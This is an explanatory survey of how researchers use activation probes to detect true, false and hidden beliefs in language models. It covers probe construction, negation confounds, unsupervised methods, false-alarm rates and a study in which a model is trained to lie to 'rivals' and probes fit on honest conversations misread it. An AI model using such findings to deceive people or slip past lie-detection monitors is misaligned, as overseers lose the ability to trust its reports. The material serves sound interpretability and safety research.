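A model can hold two beliefs equally strongly even though one is easier to change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The paper defines a belief's stability as the share of other statements, among those the model does not reject, under which the belief stays above a threshold. It estimates this by applying a probe to the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is another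 statement. Across 12 models, the strength of a belief typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than equally strong but more stable ones when a user challenged them. A report on a suspect claim should therefore include both how strongly the model believes it and how easily that belief can change.

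A single number is also inadequate when a model forms its belief while reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Before such a model starts to reason, it could arrive at any of a range of beliefs. An average would hide that some lines of reasoning lead it to the falsehood and others lead it away.

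The most serious difficulty in detecting belief in misinformation is that a model may treat a claim as true in one task and not in another, as in the gravity case. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on a thousand false statements for each of several countries, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. The false capital then scored higher than the true one in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. They also tested the models in a guessing game with eight cards naming cities. The model answers seven questions about whether a country's capital is among four given cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The rule picked the false capital in only 3 to 21 per cent of games, which was 2 to 14 percentage points more than for models trained in the same way on true statements.

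Part of this gap arises because the direct test counts a slight preference for Berlin as much as an overwhelming one. The game's rule can also correct a single stray answer. But the game was not too hard for most of the models, since seven of the eight found the right capital in 84 to 99 per cent of games after true training. They used ordinary knowledge in the game much more reliably than they used the false capitals, so a value of z estimated from the direct questions would have predicted the games badly. The direct test also missed some effects of false training. After half as much of it, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice moved from the true capital to the false one.

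Finally, a claim may have several parts, and a model may repeat only some of them. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. It stated in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. A test that looked only for the figure of 183 would have missed eight of the 15 answers that repeated the story.

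## How does a probe read true and false from a model's activations?

Deference to the user or a higher standard for saying "yes" can change a model's answer during the computation that produces it. A probe doesn't need the answer, because it scores a statement from an activation the model computes while reading it. To test the model trained on inverse cube gravity, a researcher would have it read "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" and check the probe's score.

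A probe can only work if the model computes something about truth as it reads. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that it should, because the truth of one sentence helps to predict the next. A text is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by discussing other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how such a signal can form. They trained a one-layer toy model on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps and, over a much longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. If large models learn in the same way, part of what they learn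 is which statements appear together. They could therefore group a falsehood with true statements if the training text regularly placed it among them.

### Building a probe

The researcher starts with statements known to be true or false. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 of them about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, they took a table of facts and made false statements by copying a value from the wrong row, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The true and false statements then have the same form, which makes it hard for a classifier to separate them by style.

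The next choice is which activation to copy, since a model with 32 layers computes 32 of them for every token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found the useful ones by experimenting on the Llama 2 models. They asked a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and recorded how much each one changed the log-probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE". Activations over the city's name had an effect, probably because they represented the city. Those at the end of the prompt also had an effect, and they already encoded the answer. A third group, between these two, was over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the model stores information about the whole statement there,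 and built their probes on that group. For the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, they used the activation for the full stop at layer 15.

Middle layers have worked well in other models too. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers, from the middle of the model to the end, and did best with layer 20 of 32 in Meta's OPT-6.7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the directions that separate true from false with and without added context. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers but converged in the middle ones, so a probe fitted to an early layer might fail when other text precedes the statement.

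The researcher then fits the classifier. Each activation in Azaria and Mitchell's models has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the procedure. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three true statements have the activations (4, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 2), and three false ones have (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, −1). The average is (5, 2) for the true statements and (1, 0) for the false ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 2), which points from the average false statement to the average true one. This is the truth direction, and the midpoint between the averages is (3, 1). In symbols, a new statement with activation x gets the score

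s = θ · (x − m), with θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

where μ(true) and μ(false) are the averages, m is the midpoint, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" has the activation (4, 0). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (1, −1), and the score is 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2. Because the score is positive, the statement falls on the true side. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to 0.88. A statement with the activation (2, 1) would score −4, which converts to 0.02.

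The 0.88 depends partly on the length of the truth direction, so it should not be read as the model's degree of belief. If the researcher halved the direction to (2, 1), it would point the same way and sort every statement as before, but the 0.88 would become 0.73. To use the score as a probability, the researcher must check it against statements of known truth. About 88 per cent of those that score 0.88 should be true.

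Logistic regression, the most common alternative, uses a score of the same form but adjusts the direction and cut-off to give the correct labels the highest possible probability, instead of computing averages. This may produce a different direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that truth shifts an activation along (1, 0), statement length shifts it along (1, 1), and true and false statements are equally long on average. The effect of length cancels out in the averages, so the difference of means recovers (1, 0). Logistic regression will give a direction close to (1, −1), because length has no effect along that direction and truth still does. This direction separates true from false statements better, but it isn't the direction in which truth moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means for this reason. The choice matters most when a researcher wants to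 shift an activation along the truth direction and see whether the model's answers change.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on statements unlike those used to fit it. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. With the best layer, accuracy averaged 71 per cent for OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50. Llama's accuracy was 92 per cent for cities but only 69 per cent for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the training text contained much less about the elements. If so, low accuracy on a topic may reflect gaps in what the model learned as much as a fault in the probe.

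### From a small network to a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It can learn a curved boundary between true and false, so truth doesn't have to lie along a single direction. But it still depends on whatever marks truth in five topics also marking it in the sixth.

A myth that people often repeat is probable text, so a bad detector would mistake it for something the model believes. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 for truth and the second 0.62. It did less well with unusual words, scoring "Kevin Durant is basketeer" at 0.05 although "basketeer" means a basketball player.

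The classifier also performed poorly on sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. It labelled roughly 70 per cent of these 245 sentences as true, though only about half were, and its accuracy was between 56 and 64 per cent depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off. For the best layer, this raised the cut-off from 0.5 to around 0.88 and accuracy on the remaining sentences to 71 per cent. So a cut-off that suits tidy test statements can be far too low for sentences a model writes itself.

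Marks and Tegmark made the stronger assumption that truth lies along one straight line in activation space, and they tested it more severely. They trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites with "smaller", then applied them to statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were more than 95 per cent accurate in the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, although the two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except being true or false. To check whether the probes were only detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These did worse than chance on some sets of statements in which the true ones are improbable, such as negations. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement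 false.

They also tested whether the model uses the truth direction, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition for belief. They found the direction using statements about cities, added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and asked the model to label those statements. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found by difference of means scored 0.77, and the one found by logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55.

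These results show that the direction affects answers, but they don't show that it represents only truth. A direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from the nonfactual text scored 0.70 in the smaller model, nearly as high as the one from true and false statements about cities. They also used only uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that their probes might therefore detect what is commonly believed, a worry raised by Herrmann and Levinstein. Such a probe would classify a popular myth as true even if the model represents it as false.

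### Separating truth from negation

Some early probes failed on sentences containing "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain this by two directions in the activations. True statements always lie on the same side along the first direction, but their side along the second depends on polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. True negated statements therefore lie on the same side of the second direction as false affirmative ones. The table shows how this affects a probe, using invented activations whose first number represents general truth and whose second represents the part that depends on polarity.

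| Statement | Activation | Score of a probe trained on affirmative statements | Score of a probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

With only the two affirmative statements, the difference of means is (2, 4), and the resulting probe classifies both of them correctly but both negated ones wrongly. With all four statements, the second number cancels out, the difference becomes (2, 0), and every score has the right sign. The second number in this example could represent how closely two names belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature of this kind, and they too found that adding opposites to the training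 statements helped probes generalize.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in several models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They used it to build a classifier, trained it only on simple affirmative and negated statements, and tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model had reason to lie. *Truth is Universal* reports an accuracy of 95 per cent, against 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. The method removes one known confusion, but there may be others. In a discussion of the paper, Bürger conceded that the general direction might combine simpler features, which could diverge on text unlike any the researchers tested.

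### Finding the direction without labels

All these probes need someone to label statements as true or false, and a labeller who shares a misconception will pass it on to the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

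Each yes-or-no question produces a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The most obvious difference between their activations comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability p of being true. The method searches for the probe with the lowest average value, over all questions, of

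L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also have zero consistency loss. The other term, the confidence loss, penalizes such a probe because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The total is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 1 + 0 = 1 if both are zero. To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes" in the first example.

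Swapping the two probabilities in that case would leave the loss at 0.05. The method can therefore sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with each group treated as true and reported the higher result, though they also describe how compound statements could, in principle, identify the true group.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. In another test, the researchers placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. The model may only have been reacting to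 an unusual prompt, rather than imitating the errors while still believing the truth, because Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the questions at the start had correct answers.

The method assumes that truth is the feature that best satisfies the two losses, but any property that one member of each pair has and the other lacks can also satisfy them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. For misinformation, one such feature might be whether most people would accept the answer.

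### How recent work uses these probes

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use these designs, often as ready-made tools. *LUMOS* (2026) applies Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to multiple-choice questions. It chooses the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions, scores each of the four options at its final token, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's choice, so it needs no cut-off. Other work examines the probes themselves. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) re-examines the same classifier, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that truth readings depend on superficial resemblance. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes transfer poorly to long conversations unless the falsehood comes at the very end.

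*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) treats a probe's output as a measure of what a model believes. The researchers had models write biographies and other texts, split these into single claims, kept those that a logistic regression probe accepted, and finetuned the models on them. Afterwards, 77 per cent of the claims in Mistral 7B's biographies were correct, compared with 70 per cent when the researchers instead kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and 55 per cent when they finetuned on Wikipedia's own text. The probe must have picked up something useful beyond whether a claim was true, since selecting claims by checking them against Wikipedia worked less well.

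### Whether activations hold more than answers show

If a probe can beat a model's own answers, the model may know things that it doesn't say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They take a question and a set of plausible answers, form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and measure knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

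K depends on the function used to score the answers. An external function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions about who married a person, who made a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They tried three external scores. Two used the probability that the model would write the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third used the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked, and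 it performed best of the three in every comparison.

The internal score came from a logistic regression probe, which Gekhman and colleagues trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. They avoided questions that the model couldn't answer, because a probe trained on those might learn to detect the model's ignorance instead of its errors.

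One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs to rank. Gemma had a 0.76 probability of writing "BMW", and its probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. When Gemma was asked to judge each answer, it ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, an answer Gemma never produced in 1,000 attempts.

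K was higher for the probe than for the best external score in every combination of model and question type. The gap averaged 40 per cent, but it was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. These figures are relative, so if an external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a gap of 40 per cent would mean that the probe ranked 70 per cent correctly. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the correct answer.

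The definition compares the probe with every possible external score, but the experiment compared it with only three. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions, while the external scores involved no training. Some knowledge missing from a model's answers is visible in its output probabilities. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that the correct answer was Llama 3 8B's most probable token for 17.2 per cent of questions in one dataset, and among its five most probable for 57.9 per cent. They counted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer, which must inflate the second figure. The external scores in *Inside-Out* already use such probabilities, so this kind of knowledge can't explain the whole gap, but a better external score might narrow it.

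### Why probes and answers disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier, more modest explanation of why probes are more accurate than a model's answers. It compared the two on three sets of questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are much older and weaker than current models. In one case, a model answered that the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe's output favoured "no".

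"Cognitive Dissonance" distinguishes three kinds of disagreement between a probe and a model's answers. In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe's confidence is low. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others. The paper calls it "deception" when both have high confidence and only the probe is right, although it doesn't claim that the models intend to deceive anyone.

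Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. The probes were well calibrated, meaning that when they gave a probability of 70 per cent, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, but the models' answers were badly calibrated on two of the three sets. On a hard question, a probe may give a probability near 50 per cent and be right slightly more often than the model's answer. The probe can therefore be more accurate on average even when the model has no firm belief about the answer. Cases of "deception" were common only in one set of true and false assertions, on which the probes also made many errors. The models' answers on that set were barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed this result.

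Two further results suggest that activations aren't just a more accurate version of the answers. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1 per cent accurate and the probe 88.6 per cent, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5 per cent, so the answers must have contained information that the probe missed. Liu and colleagues also finetuned GPT2-XL on questions with known answers, so that its answers, like the probe, benefited from training. The finetuned model's answers were then more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets. Some of a probe's advantage therefore seems to come from its training rather than its access to activations.

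This explanation applies less well to *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. A general signal of uncertainty would raise or lower all of those answers' scores together without changing their order. But K counts a narrow win as much as a clear one. In the Volvo case, the probe gave "Volvo" 0.080 and the incorrect "BMW Group" 0.065. Even "Volvo Buses" scored only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. The probe ranked the answers correctly, but its scores don't show that the model was convinced any of them was true.

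### From hidden knowledge to hidden false belief

*Inside-Out* reports evidence of hidden knowledge, meaning that a model's activations indicate the truth when its answers are wrong. This doesn't establish that models also hide misinformation, which would mean that their activations indicate a falsehood when their answers are right. A model could fail to express many of the truths it stores and still have no concealed falsehoods.

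It is also harder to show that a model holds a false belief when it answers correctly. Researchers judge a probe by how often it agrees with the facts, so when the probe favours a falsehood and the model answers correctly, they normally count this as the probe's error. Such cases are not rare. On two of Liu and colleagues' three sets of questions, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Someone looking for concealed misinformation could present every such case as a discovery, but most are probably the probe's mistakes.

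The definition in *Inside-Out* can be reversed to test for a hidden false belief. For a suspect claim, the tester would measure the share of pairs in which the false answer outranks a correct one, once with an internal score and once with the best external score. Such a belief should make that share high with the internal score and low with the external one. As with the behavioural measures, the tester would need many questions whose answers depend on the claim and, as a baseline, falsehoods that the model does not believe.

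Even a high internal share would not be enough to show a belief in the working sense. An answer that a model never produces in 1,000 attempts may still be detectable in its activations, but it has little influence on what the model writes when asked. A false claim could be present in the same way, perhaps because the model has stored it as something that other people say. Before calling it a belief, a researcher would have to show that the claim affects how the model does other tasks, or that pushing the activations away from it changes the model's conclusions.

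## How can a false belief be told apart from a faulty probe?

A probe trained on well-settled facts could label "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" as true for two reasons. The model may believe the claim, in which case the probe has worked, or the probe may have mislabeled a claim that the model represents as false. The score can be identical in both cases, and grading the probe against the facts would count both as errors.

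Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trace this problem to the labels. Researchers label each training statement by whether it is true, but they want the probe to recover how the model represents it, and they rarely know what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model might place the city in the wrong country or might never have encountered it. Training rewards the probe for matching the label even when the label differs from what the model has learned. A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to read what the model represents.

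### Why most flagged claims could be false alarms

Suppose a researcher applies a probe to 1,000 false claims, of which the model believes 20, and the probe is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the model believes the claim. It will flag 19 of the 20 believed claims. It will also flag 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49. Only 19 of the 68 flags, or 28 per cent, are correct.

The result depends heavily on how many of the claims the model believes and how accurate the probe is:

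| Claims the model believes, out of 1,000 | Accuracy of the probe | Believed claims flagged | Other claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 83% | 17 | 167 | 9% |
| 200 | 95% | 190 | 40 | 83% |

The 83 per cent in the third row is the average accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for Llama 2 7B on topics the classifier was not trained on. The last row might describe a weak model tested on a list of popular myths. A capable model probably believes a much smaller share of any list of known falsehoods, so as models improve, a larger proportion of the alarms from a probe of the same quality will be false.

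Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a probe for detecting false beliefs. With the same numbers, the 95 per cent probe scores 93.2 per cent when judged against the facts, because all 68 flags count as errors. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score 98 per cent. To score 100 per cent, a probe would have to miss every false belief. It could do this if the model also represented which claims textbooks accept, and the probe read that instead. A researcher who tries several layers and keeps the most accurate probe could therefore discard the one that reads beliefs best.

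### Evidence from outside the probe

A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If it is also right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to the probe's, it will confirm about 18 of the 19 believed claims but only two or three of the 49 false alarms, raising the share of flags that are correct from 28 to 88 per cent. A second probe trained on the same statements may repeat the first one's mistakes, in which case the share may hardly rise.

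One way to check a probe's result is to test the model's behaviour. If the probe flags a belief in inverse cube gravity and the model also calculates that attraction falls to a twenty-seventh at three times the distance, a probe error would not explain the calculation. This check works less well the more thoroughly the belief is hidden, because the researcher may not find a task that reveals it.

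Applying the same probe to a version of the model that should not hold the belief can also expose errors. When Slocum and colleagues wrote their implanted claims as conversations between a user and an assistant, their probes leaned towards the false versions in both the retrained model and the original. The researchers suspected that the probes worked less well on conversations. Without that comparison, the retrained model's scores would have looked like evidence of belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly reports differences between scores instead of the scores themselves, because putting statements into a chat format shifted the scores up or down, although the truth direction stayed the same. For a misconception from pretraining, however, there may be no earlier version of the model to use as a baseline.

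A researcher can test the probe on similar false claims. If the probe labels both "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" and "Gravity follows an inverse fourth-power law" as true, that is weak evidence that the model believes either one. A claim is a much better candidate for a false belief if the probe scores it well above a dozen equally plausible alternatives. The claim might still score higher because people repeat it more often, so the researcher should also test common myths that the model is known to reject.

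### When correctness and the model's judgement conflict

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) offers some hope that a probe's apparent errors can be informative. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, and each model answered each question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept the pair only if, for each answer, the model gave either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 70 per cent.

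Lu compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, while one that detects the model's own judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu trained a difference-of-means probe on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. (AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random endorsed wrong answer above a random rejected right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it.

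A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let RE and RR be the average activations for right answers that the model endorsed and rejected, and WE and WR the same for wrong answers. When correctness and judgement agree, a probe sees only RE and WR, and the difference between them has two parts:

RE − WR = ½[(RE − RR) + (WE − WR)] + ½[(RE − WE) + (RR − WR)]

The first half of the right-hand side, the judgement part, compares endorsed with rejected answers of the same correctness, and the second, the correctness part, compares right with wrong answers with the same judgement. Lu tested each part separately on the conflicting cases. The judgement part carried over to the other subject every time, with an AUROC between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness part scored between 0.167 and 0.441, so it tended to rank answers in the wrong order. The judgement part also carried over to TruthfulQA, a set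 of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The overall pattern held after Lu controlled for the probability the model assigned to each answer.

A probe trained on correct labels gave high scores to wrong answers that the model took to be right, which is roughly what someone looking for false beliefs would want. However, Lu notes that a model's judgement may reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is, as well as the evidence for it. Few of these judgements can have been firm beliefs, because the models had given both right and wrong answers to every question in the test. The beliefs were also not hidden, since the models expressed them when asked. The experiment makes it plausible that a probe can reflect a model's mistaken judgement, but it does not show how often this is why a probe gives a wrong answer a high score.

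### Negation and other people's opinions

A probe is more likely to be at fault when a claim differs in form from the training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, showed this with negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B, trained it on affirmative statements and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". It did worse than chance in five of six tests. It still did poorly after they added the affirmative version of every test sentence to the training set, along with 550 labelled statements about companies and their negations.

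This failure could easily look like a false belief, because corrections of misinformation are often negations. If a probe labels "Vaccines do not cause autism" as false, the model may seem to believe the myth. The researcher should therefore also score "Vaccines cause autism". If the probe labels both statements as false, it has failed the coherence condition, and neither score is good evidence about what the model believes.

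Later work suggests that the fault lay in those probes and not in the models. *Truth is Universal* showed that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can separate truth from polarity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) extends such tests to other logical transformations, and Lu cites it as evidence that some truth directions carry over to these transformations. But someone had to notice that negation was a problem before the probes could be fixed. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that if some labels are wrong, a probe that detects what people commonly believe could outscore one that detects truth.

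Unsupervised methods don't need labels, but they leave the same ambiguity. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can achieve zero loss under Contrast-Consistent Search by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". A probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 whenever the question ends with "Banana", and reverse them for "Shed". The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both parts of the loss are zero even though the probe has learned nothing about the answers.

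The proof shows only that such a probe exists, so the researchers also tested whether training finds it. The task was to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. The unsupervised methods did well with ordinary prompts. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by that word. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

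Alice's opinion is much like a popular myth, since a model can represent what people say about a subject separately from what is true. The activations in this experiment contained both kinds of information, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Labels would remove this confusion if the training set contained enough cases where popular opinion and fact differ. Myths that the model firmly rejects are especially useful, because a probe that only detects popularity will wrongly flag them.

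### Rewording a statement

A probe may also fail because a statement is worded unusually. Testing an existing probe on new wordings can't show whether the fault is in the probe or in the model's representation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained new probes on the altered statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. If a new probe still could not separate true statements from false ones, the model's representations of the two must have become less distinct, at least for the kinds of probe they used.

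Researchers measured how unusual each set of statements was by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives the actual words low probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and the same happened across ten models and four sets of statements. The fall was much steeper in some cases than in others. The slope of the fitted line was −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, for example, but −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. Probes on questions that a model had answered correctly deteriorated about as fast as probes on the full set.

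Negation was an exception, because probes trained and tested on negated statements worked about as well as probes for the original statements. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier negation failures to the trained probes. Translation, by contrast, barely raised perplexity but considerably reduced the separation.

When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether each statement was true, its answers deteriorated faster than the probes did, so these results do not show that a probe is less reliable than the model's answers. With enough typos, a model may fail to interpret a sentence, and then there is no clear judgement for a probe to find. Many of the alterations were also artificial. Still, if a flag disappears when someone restates the claim in ordinary language, the original score may have depended on the wording. A probe should give similar scores across several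 natural wordings before anyone treats them as evidence of a belief.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found a more severe failure in a different kind of probe. Zolfaghari finetuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. On the original questions, each model's best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On 106 reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the rewording replaced words, changed the sentence structure or translated the question into another language and back.

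These probes distinguished an "honest" copy from a "dishonest" one, so an ordinary truth probe may not collapse in the same way. The study's control experiment is more relevant to false beliefs. Zolfaghari finetuned two further copies on random data that did not differ in honesty, and probes could tell those apart too, with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher. Finetuning evidently leaves a detectable mark whatever the model is trained on. The direction of this mark was largely unrelated to the honesty direction, but a probe used to compare a retrained model with its original might still appear to detect a new false belief when it has only detected the retraining.

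### When the truth is also the expected answer

Rewording would not help if the probe had learned the wrong property because two properties always coincided in its training statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a simple case in which a model receives a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either one.

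Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to play this game until it gave rivals the false answer every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals. With rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, and swapping the positive and negative cases turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the expected answer. A new probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, detected the true value with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth or had found a way to disguise it.

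The new probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test how much that contributed. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have detected the value copied from the prompt instead of anything the model had worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. A probe could not recover the value in the first 16 layers but recovered it perfectly by layer 24, which makes simple copying less likely there. However, Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive reliably in that version, so the most striking result comes from the simpler game.

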